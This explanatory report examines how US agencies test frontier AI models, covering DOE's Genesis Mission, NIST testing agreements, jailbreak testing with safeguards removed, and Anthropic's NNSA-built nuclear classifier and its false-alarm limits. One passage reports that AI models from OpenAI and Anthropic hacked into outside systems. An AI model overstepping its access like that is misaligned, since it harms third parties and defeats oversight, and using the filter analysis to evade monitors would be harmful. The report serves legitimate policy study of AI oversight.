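More than 100 scientists took part at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, working on subjects from grid optimisation to sampling soil microbes. PNNL's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025) quotes a data scientist at the lab who thought the day "won over a lot of AI skeptics". One manager, unimpressed by earlier AI tools, leapt to his feet to show a colleague his results. These reactions suggest that the models were useful, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because scientists can't check answers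 to open research questions in an afternoon.

Under the ground rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants were asked to save their prompts, the models' outputs and their own notes. Laboratory leaders reviewed the collection for sensitive material, and the AI companies could then ask for further removals. After that, both the laboratories and the companies could use the collection for research, evaluation and training models. Both sides had to review any publication based on it, and results could not be linked to a named model unless every participating company agreed.

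The companies got several thousand expert questions, many with an expert's judgment of the answer, which are expensive to buy. The laboratories got a day with the newest models and a record of where the models failed. But questions that companies may train on are much less useful for testing later models. Under the publication rule, if one company's model had done badly in nuclear chemistry, the laboratories could have told that company but could not have named it publicly without both companies' agreement. These rules governed one event and do not necessarily apply to DOE's formal safety tests.

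By December 2025, 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy (DOE) for the Genesis Mission. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. DOE also required applications for its larger research awards to include an industry partner. Lockwood found it unclear what companies would gain from joining those projects.

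The national laboratories speed up AI development partly by supplying data, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Developers are running short of good training data on the internet. The laboratories have decades of experimental records, and their supercomputers can produce new data by simulating processes such as nuclear reactions and the decay of materials in detail unmatched elsewhere. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave DOE $150 million to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". The law also calls for "self-improving AI models", which CSIS interprets as a cycle in which a laboratory's discoveries train models that then help design the next experiments.

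### What the testers gain

The 2024 national security memorandum directed DOE to work out how to move a company's model into a secure government facility quickly. Three months later, the Venado agreement put OpenAI's models on a weapons laboratory's own computer for research. Lawyers and engineers who have solved that problem for research should find it easier to solve again for testing. New computers such as Lux also give DOE more capacity that it could assign to tests, although Genesis projects will also need time on them.

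Familiarity with the models probably matters as much. An evaluator who rarely uses a model may ask it poor questions and report that it lacks a capability that a determined attacker would find in a week. Staff who use models daily learn which tools to connect and when to tell a model to check its own work. The jam session gave about 1,500 people some initial practice, but with models that are now far out of date. The Model Access Gateway should be more useful because it gives staff newer models as they appear.

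Researchers who use the shared gateway get each model as its maker supplies it, normally with safeguards in place. A capability evaluation may need the model without its safeguards, or before its release, and the company has to agree to that separately.

DOE's Genesis teams need to know whether an AI agent is reliable enough to operate an expensive instrument, and methods for evaluating this could also be used in safety testing. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes four laboratory-led projects that the department chose in October to build robotics testbeds. Oak Ridge's project is to develop evaluations that other groups can rerun independently, which many tests of frontier models don't allow.

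### What testing may lose

Risk testing and Genesis draw on the same scarce experts. A radiochemist who can judge whether a model's answer about plutonium is dangerous can probably also help train a model for reactor design. There seems to be no public count of how laboratory staff divide their time, so it is hard to tell whether Genesis has taken anyone away from testing. But Genesis has stronger official backing. It has numbered challenges, an annual report to the president and an under secretary who lobbies Congress for it, while the published instruction to test models for nuclear risk lapsed in June 2026.

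Lost staff would make the competition worse. At a congressional hearing covered by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Representative Deborah Ross welcomed the Genesis Mission but said that the administration had "fired world-class scientists" and cancelled billions of dollars in grants. Ross is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but her point about capacity does not depend on party, because new computers do not replace people who can recognise a wrong answer.

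Reliance on suppliers is another drawback. If a laboratory builds its daily work around one company's model, that company can disrupt the work by raising prices or retiring the model. The government can disrupt it too, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. DOE has promised that Genesis products will be "architecture-agnostic", so that they do not depend on one supplier's technology, and the gateway offers a choice of models. The later discussion of independence covers whether a laboratory that depends on a company's credits can judge its models fairly.

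Open-weight models of DOE's own would reduce this dependence but add a new risk, because DOE cannot take back the weights or monitor their use once it releases them. A scientific model that is good at designing enzymes may also contain information about toxins, so any testing for that needs to happen before release.

AI-directed experiments add physical hazards. A chemist may notice if a chatbot suggests the wrong solvent, but an agent that controls a robot may pour it without anyone checking. At the light sources and electron-beam facilities that interest SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, some decisions take microseconds, so no human can approve each one. The October projects address some of these hazards. Brookhaven's is to compile a "verified failure atlas" of how laboratory robots go wrong, and to check whether the robot arm moved correctly and whether the experiment gave a valid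 result. Argonne's includes safety mechanisms, and Oak Ridge's includes safety tests.

The projects mainly address accidents and bad science rather than misuse. Lack of hands-on skill is one obstacle to making a dangerous substance from written instructions, and a robotic laboratory that follows plain-English requests partly removes it. DOE's own laboratories can vet their users and monitor the orders. But DOE wants other institutions to reuse the robot skills and software from these projects, and some may check less carefully.

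### Whether any required safeguard concerns model risk

Order 14363 has several security provisions. Section 3(b) requires the platform to meet rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Section 3(d) requires "risk-based cybersecurity measures" in the plan for bringing in outside data, and section 5(a) encourages other agencies to take similar measures. Section 5(c) requires the secretary to set strict rules for outside partners' access to data, models and computers, ensure that the partners comply with export controls, and apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users.

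All these measures protect government data and machines from people. Vetting also reduces misuse indirectly, because a screened researcher is less likely than a stranger to ask for help with a nerve agent. But no clause requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before it is added to the platform, to limit what an AI agent may do in a laboratory, or to report incidents of unexpected model behavior. The closest provision is the review of robotic laboratories, which had to cover the "technical and operational standards needed". Those could include safety standards, though the text does not mention them.

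The reporting section has the same gap. The energy secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's status, integration among the laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and anything else the mission needs. A secretary worried about a model could raise it under the last heading but doesn't have to, and the report does not have to be made public.

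DOE may well do more than the order requires. Its laboratories had safety rules for chemicals, radiation and machinery long before AI, and those rules still apply when software gives the instructions. The omission matters more for harms outside the laboratory, such as the misuse of a released model, which workplace safety rules were not written to prevent.

### The security concerns from CSIS

The CSIS commentary, which seems to predate the Genesis Mission, accepts that the partnerships can strengthen American defence but warns about hacking. The weapons laboratories keep classified nuclear systems on networks with no outside connection, but much of the surrounding computing is less isolated, including the systems staff use to train AI models and prepare data. Companies and universities that share data with a laboratory add more ways in. A spy might not need to attack Los Alamos if a partner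 with weaker security held the same dataset. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

Model weights would be a valuable target because a rival who stole them would save the cost of training. CSIS also warns that if foreign hackers broke into a weapons laboratory only to steal a company's AI model, American officials might mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate far more harshly than they would over ordinary commercial theft. The threat of harsher retaliation might deter some attackers, as CSIS acknowledges, but only those who know what else is on the network.

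CSIS recommends that Congress renew a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats, and that the government treat frontier AI developers as critical infrastructure. It also recommends strict identity checks for the American Science Cloud, the data-sharing system that DOE is building for the laboratories and their partners, and wants the most sensitive data kept within the laboratories.

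DOE does not appear to have answered CSIS directly. The closest thing to a reply is Gil's interview with FedScoop in February 2026, in which he said that the Genesis teams had included a "red-team, blue-team element" from the first day. One group attacks the system with AI while another defends it, and both learn from the result. Gil said, "We're going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves". He also discussed research security in April on a podcast, CSIS's *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?*

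The approach is a sensible way to find technical vulnerabilities in the platform. It helps less with a careless partner, because DOE's red team may have no right to attack a university's systems. The platform's conveniences make the partners' security more important. With single sign-on, DOE relies partly on each institution to confirm who its users are, and Silk Typhoon steals access keys like those advertised in the July video. DOE can limit the damage from stolen keys by making keys expire quickly and restricting what each one can access.

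*DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a set of Department of Energy slides dated 27 March, said a group of experts from across the department was still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The order's deadline for a secure data plan had passed three days earlier, but the two plans may not be the same, so the slides do not prove that the department was late. A better firewall would not remove the risk that officials mistake commercial theft for an attack on nuclear systems, and neither the slides nor Gil's remarks in February address it.

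## How a company's model reaches government testers

No federal law requires an AI company to show the government a model before releasing it, so officials see a model early only when its developer agrees. Developers can arrange this in two ways. They can sign an agreement with the NIST centre, as at least five companies have. Since August 2026, they can also use the voluntary framework under Order 14409, which the security agencies lead. A model with strong hacking skills could go through both, and officials do not appear to have explained whether one review can replace the other.

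### The agreements with the NIST centre

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The memoranda set the terms on which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so the government could not sue a company that stopped cooperating.

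Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST added that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not publish the old or new texts, but the emphasis has clearly moved from safety, the main subject of the 2024 announcement, to national security in the 2026 one, which lists "the state of international AI competition" among the things the government hopes to understand.

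One of the newer companies may have signed well before May. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs", although the agency had announced only two by then. But the wording is ambiguous because the same entry also lists the British institute and a federal procurement agency.

### What the testers receive

The March slides give the clearest public account of what a memorandum provides. The centre gets "privileged access" to models before and after release. It shares its results confidentially, so that developers can improve their safeguards and testers can improve their methods. The company also waives its terms of service, which lets testers try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts or other tricks, known as jailbreaking. Without the waiver, testers might well lose their accounts for repeatedly asking about subjects such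 as nerve agents.

Developers "frequently" give testers a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testers still need the ordinary version to see how well the safeguards work. NIST has not said which companies supply these versions or what share of tests use them.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which testers would need for any question containing weapon-design secrets. No public record shows how often a company has moved an unreleased model onto a system approved for classified information.

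After release, the centre can test the product customers use, including its filters, and test it again when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

The limits of this access are harder to establish. *US to evaluate upcoming models* pointed out that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it would impose because of a test result. NIST's announcements and slides do not mention access to a model's weights, its training data or the developer's unpublished test results. They also do not mention a minimum testing time, a right to delay a release or a duty to fix what testers find. The unpublished agreements may include some of these terms. Access to the weights would make a large difference, because testers who reach a model only through the company's servers can fine-tune it only as far as the company allows.

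### The TRAINS task force

The NIST centre is small and does not employ experts on every danger, so it uses experts from other agencies. In November 2024 it set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Department of Defense, including the NSA; DOE and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the new members.

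The agencies mostly contribute expertise from their ordinary work. DOE's laboratories know nuclear and radiological materials, the NSA and CISA know hacking, and the National Institutes of Health knows biology. The Defense Department can judge conventional military uses, which the task force also covers. Members develop tests together and can run joint red-teaming exercises.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is one of the ten laboratories. Its first representatives were Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). A psychologist is a sensible choice because the harm someone can do with a model depends partly on how they use it.

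Evaluators from the member agencies give feedback through TRAINS, and the centre shares results with the developer in confidence. The task force also aims to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to NIST's slides. A company that gives testers a model without safeguards, hoping to learn how to protect it, may therefore also be showing the NSA's intelligence collectors what the model can do. Biden's 2023 order restricted DOE's evaluation work to guarding against threats, but NIST's public descriptions of the agreements contain no similar restriction.

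### What "more than 40 evaluations" counts

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on leading models that were still unreleased. If all of them took place after the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month.

The figure counts evaluations, not models. NIST gave it right after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and published no breakdown. If testers examined one model for hacking, biology and chemistry and then checked it again after launch, they might have recorded one evaluation or four. An afternoon's run of an automated benchmark and a month's work by a team of specialists could each count as one. The mention of unreleased models is more informative than the total because it shows that companies give testers models the public cannot yet use.

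### The 30-day window

Under Order 14409, the test for a "covered frontier model" is classified, so a company whose model is good at hacking should expect to have to ask the government whether the model qualifies, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. The order does not define that term, but it refers to strengthening the security of critical infrastructure, so the partners might include a bank or a power company that would use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses.

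The review period in the White House text is measured back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a company planned to give a model to utilities on 31 March, officials could have it from 1 March, and the public might get it in May. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order's wording.

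The unpublished framework that contains the details is not itself classified, according to Constantin. Officials presented it to companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, describes some of the contents. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

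Even the companies that were shown the document had trouble using it, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so a month later they were working largely from memory. They still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model or exactly which models counted. One person told Axios that, in defining a frontier model, the government had in effect assumed companies would know when they were making one.

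The best-documented government reviews took place before the framework was ready. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reports that the administration approved access customer by customer during the limited launch of GPT-5.6. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that hours after OpenAI announced the restriction on 26 June, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI fully released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the restriction.

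*‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July. After the June export controls, Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before offering them again. These cases show that the government can get access quickly when it wants to, but not whether the 30-day window works, because no company or agency seems to have published the dates of a review under the finished framework.

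### The request to test in America first

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, but also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies". The official described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

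Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some American organisations, and it said it was working with the government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. It is less clear what OpenAI did, and the company declined to comment on the request.

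The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find holes in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each organisation that holds an early copy is another target for thieves. But testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel. If the American review runs close to the launch date, British testers get the model when the public does. They may also find problems that the Americans missed. The claim that this was long-standing policy is hard to reconcile with the 2024 agreements, under which the American institute planned to work closely with the British one on feedback to the same two companies.

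The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request within weeks. Developers could again share models with the British institute before release, according to Reuters' account of the report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

OpenAI and Anthropic could legally have treated the September message as a request and declined it. But the export controls on Anthropic's models were only three months in the past, so refusing would have been an obvious commercial risk.

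### Where the route fails

Some developers will never volunteer their models for testing. The framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The NIST centre can test open-weight Chinese models, but only once they are public. The same is true of American open models, because the framework excludes them. This exclusion may be the framework's most serious gap, because a developer cannot fix an open model that does badly in a test after release.

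Smaller American companies may not take part because they know too little about the framework, a concern reported in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Most of their models are less capable and probably less dangerous, though a small company that specialises in hacking tools or biology could be an exception.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to the product, but testing that late leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. Testing an early version leaves more time, but months of further training may make the results obsolete.

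A model can also cause harm before any government review begins. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models, according to Forlini. Axios found that the framework contained no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. As of early September, Congress had not passed a law defining an incident or specifying who should investigate one. On 9 October the White House's AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

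The model may also change after the test. A developer might train it further, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter that paying customers complained about. The agreements let the NIST centre test again after release, but there is no public sign that companies must report such changes. Testers could rerun their automated tests on the released version, but these would miss problems that only a human expert would notice.

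Secrecy can make it harder to test a model and design safeguards for it, even when the company cooperates fully. Only people with the right clearance can run a classified test, and the developer's engineers may not be allowed to see the details. Order 14409 lets officials share classified assessments with developers "as appropriate". An engineer who learns that a model crossed the hacking threshold, but not which tasks it completed, has little information for designing a safeguard.

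Everyone involved has little time. When PNNL joined TRAINS, Hodas said that people often adopt new technology before they can fully understand its limits. On 22 September 2026, two companies launched a total of three models, and a small testing centre that wanted to examine them all before launch would have had to do so at the same time.

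## How laboratories test for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons risk

To find out whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to compare the model's answers with secret facts. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data, which people may share only with those the government has cleared to receive it. The law makes no exception for information that someone works out independently. In the government's view, a physicist who derives a design feature this way has produced Restricted Data, and presumably an AI model could too.

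The weapons laboratories are not allowed to give an AI company the answer key, and even a short comment can reveal part of it. If a laboratory told the company which two of a model's three answers about a component were wrong, the company would know that the third was right.

### Bringing the model to the secrets

The company can send its model to the government instead. In April 2024, the NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, six months before the 2024 national security memorandum required DOE to develop such tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the model ran in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot was due to last until February 2025 and to include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

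Once a model is on an approved computer, cleared specialists can ask it anything. In expert red teaming, a weapons physicist might play an engineer in a foreign programme who is stuck on one step, and follow up on any answer that seems informed. The physicist then judges whether the answers were right and whether they would have saved a real programme time. Alarming vocabulary is a poor guide to how useful an answer is, because even a dull remark about a material may save months of work.

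Red teaming is slow, and its results depend on who asks the questions. Automated question sets are faster. Specialists write the questions and a classified answer key once, a program asks the model each question many times, and a second program grades the replies. Because the grading program uses the classified key, it has to run on the classified machine too. Staff can repeat the whole set on a new model in hours and compare the scores. But a model may improve in areas the specialists didn't think to ask about. The two methods work best together, with the red team's discoveries used to write the next set of questions.

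The NNSA has had trouble evaluating models quickly. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, began supporting an NNSA project in December 2025. The fund's project description, *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, says that "limited AI development infrastructure prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The 2024 memorandum had set February 2025 as the target for developing rapid tests, so the NNSA still lacked the means ten months later. An agency asking for money has a reason to describe its shortcomings in strong terms, but it is less likely to invent one this specific and embarrassing.

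The fund set aside $28.4 million for AI testing, wildfire monitoring and software used in radiological emergencies, but it does not publish how much goes to AI testing. The NNSA has so far committed $7.8 million of the total.

Officials can tell the company only as much about a classified test as they can write down at a lower level of secrecy. They might say that a model gave meaningful help in some broad area, or that one version was worse than the last, without explaining which answers were correct. Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the 2024 pilot, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. The best public example of what a company can receive came a year later, when the NNSA helped Anthropic build a filter.

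### The filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the filter's release on 21 August 2025. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It separates conversations that look like nuclear weapons development from those about reactors, medicine or policy.

According to Anthropic, after a year of red teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be moving towards weapons development. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they used it to build a classifier. A company can use these indicators to identify worrying conversations without being told how the weapon works.

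Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and others harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

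The filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind there were, but the three percentages give the answer. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.948*p* + 1.000(1 − *p*) = 0.962, so *p* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore dangerous by design. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 concerning ones and 81 harmless ones. The filter missed 11 of the concerning prompts and let all the harmless ones through.

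Testing 81 harmless conversations is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through all 81 without a mistake. Anthropic therefore went too far in taking the result to suggest that the filter "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". The prompts were also modelled on the NNSA's examples, so they probably resembled what the filter was built to find. If the published figures came from prompts that had already guided the adjustments, they overstate the filter's accuracy even more.

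Real conversations did prove harder to classify. Anthropic tested the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic, and during a period of tension in the Middle East it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, in which a model summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. That is a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic did not say how many it caught, and the red team used deliberately suspicious questions, which a patient spy would disguise.

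Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool, but it is not clear how many have.

In early 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The order could not switch off the filter, which runs on Anthropic's own systems. But keeping the filter up to date with new models and new ways of getting around it requires people with access to nuclear secrets, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA seems to have announced whether the agency still helps.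 Some contact between the company and government testers continued, since the NIST centre had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic by May.

### Why most alerts would be false

The share of dangerous prompts in the filter's test was many thousands of times higher than it could plausibly be in real use, which matters to anyone who has to act on the alerts. The following numbers are assumed, not published by Anthropic or the NNSA.

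Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a model and 10 are concerning. The filter detects 95% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of real concern | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All conversations | 1,009.5 | 998,990.5 | 1,000,000 |

The filter finds about 10 real cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alert is real is

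9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

A filter that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless conversations is therefore wrong in 99 of every 100 alerts. Statisticians call the share of conversations that are harmful, here 10 in a million, the base rate. When it is very low, even a tiny error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

The filter would still be useful because it cuts a million conversations to about 1,010. One reviewer spending five minutes on each could read them in a little over two working weeks. But the company should not treat an alert as evidence of guilt, because closing every flagged account would shut out about 1,000 innocent users to stop 10 guilty ones.

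Reducing false alarms would help the reviewer more than improving detection. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare the reviewer 900 conversations, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would find only half a case more on average. A second check also reduces false alarms. If it cleared 99% of the harmless alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, the reviewer would be left with about 10 false alarms and 9 real cases. Anthropic's summarising step serves as a second check, but the company has not published the step's error rates.

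The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% may also be too low. At 3.6%, which the published test can't exclude, the same million conversations would produce about 36,000 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run roughly 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Harmless prompts about nuclear physics contain no secrets and are easy to write, so a company could run this test without the NNSA's help.

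The assumption that real cases of attempted misuse exist has better support, at least in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

### What outsiders can check

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the nuclear filter protects anything. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude's data contained no nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the filter is unnecessary.

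Published information, like stolen secrets, can help someone design a nuclear weapon. In 1964, Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. The exercise showed how far published physics could take a capable person, but it left out getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, the hardest part for most would-be builders. An AI model trained on the same literature might shorten the design work or introduce confusion.

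The NNSA's red teamers spent a year questioning Claude and presumably know whether the danger is trivial or serious. Neither they nor Anthropic have published the findings, so outsiders on both sides of that question have the same evidence to go on. Secrecy can also hide a poor test. The questions may have been ambiguous, or the testers may have given up after the first refusal. Both partners also have an interest in reporting success, since Anthropic wants people to regard its product as safe and the NNSA wants money for more testing.

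Officials can reply that publishing the results would cause the harm the tests are meant to prevent, because a list of weapons questions that a model answered correctly would serve as a study guide for someone seeking such weapons. Secret results can still be checked. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs, and one laboratory could rerun another's AI tests in the same way. Congressional staff with security clearances could also read the reports. Both would be good checks, but there is no public sign that anyone has used either for the AI tests.

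The reply also applies only to the questions and answers. Without revealing anything about weapons, the NNSA could publish how many specialists took part and for how long, whether the model's safeguards were removed, how often two graders agreed, and whether the newest model did better than the previous one. Anthropic showed this was possible when it published the filter's detection rate but kept the indicators private. Outsiders can identify the weaknesses of that test only because they have the numbers.

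### Testing people as well as models

Testing for biological weapons risk poses a different problem. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle because so much is published, but published knowledge alone does not get a beginner very far. The Los Alamos report *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts biological weapons with nuclear ones. Governments can slow a nuclear programme by controlling fissile material. Biological materials occur in nature, reproduce, and can be worked with using ordinary laboratory equipment, so skill is one of the main barriers.

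Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. An experienced technician, for example, can see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy. A model could score full marks on a written exam about cell culture and still be unable to guide a beginner through the lab work.

Uplift studies test for weapons risk by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. Researchers assign volunteers at random so that the two groups are alike on average. The control group can usually use the internet, because a real attacker could too.

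In the cheaper version, volunteers answer questions or write a plan, and experts mark the answers. The experts should not know which volunteers had access to the model, since a marker who expects AI to help may give those volunteers higher marks. In a laboratory version, volunteers carry out a harmless procedure that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. Marking is more objective because assessors can check whether the bacteria grew and use an instrument to confirm the product.

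The same design would work in chemistry. Volunteers would make a non-toxic compound of similar difficulty, and researchers would measure how much they made and how pure it was. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with the NIST centre in October, tests the models themselves, so a trial with people would be needed to show whether a high-scoring model helps them in the laboratory.

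### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study to test how well experts could carry out and troubleshoot a safe laboratory procedure with GPT-4o. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), earlier research by OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats. But experiments until then had used written tasks. According to the Los Alamos announcement, the study would be the first to test a model that handled images and sound in a laboratory. OpenAI also wanted to evaluate voice systems that it had not yet released.

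Romero-Severson and colleagues published a quite different study 17 months later, in which beginner volunteers used OpenAI's o1 through text. The team had first tried the version with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to the written instructions. It also kept generating instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience took part in the final version. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had to get harmless laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, with a pass or fail each day, and anyone who failed could try once more. An instrument then checked the samples for proinsulin.

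| Result | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first try | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two tries | 3 | 4 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The ChatGPT group did better at every stage, but only ten people took part. If the model made no difference and four of the ten were always going to succeed on the first try, a random split would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. The groups differed by one person after the second try and by one confirmed product in the final count.

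The team also had an expert give brief guidance to participants who got stuck. This was sensible for a pilot that needed people to reach the later stages, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what someone could do alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their results as "consistent with" uplift and state that the study was too small for statistical significance. The summary on Los Alamos National Laboratory's website is less careful. It presents the findings as showing ways that AI can raise novices' skills, and describes the volunteers as learning to "produce and purify insulin". The published procedure stopped at detecting proinsulin and did not include purifying it.

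### What the pilot taught about design

The report is most useful as a guide to running the next study. The main difficulty was that too many people could do the task without AI. If four of five people in the control group succeed, even a very good model has almost no room to improve on them. Romero-Severson and colleagues call a task "resolving" if few or none of the control group can finish it. Finding one that is also safe and realistic could take a long series of trial runs, so they recommend choosing a realistic task and adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples.

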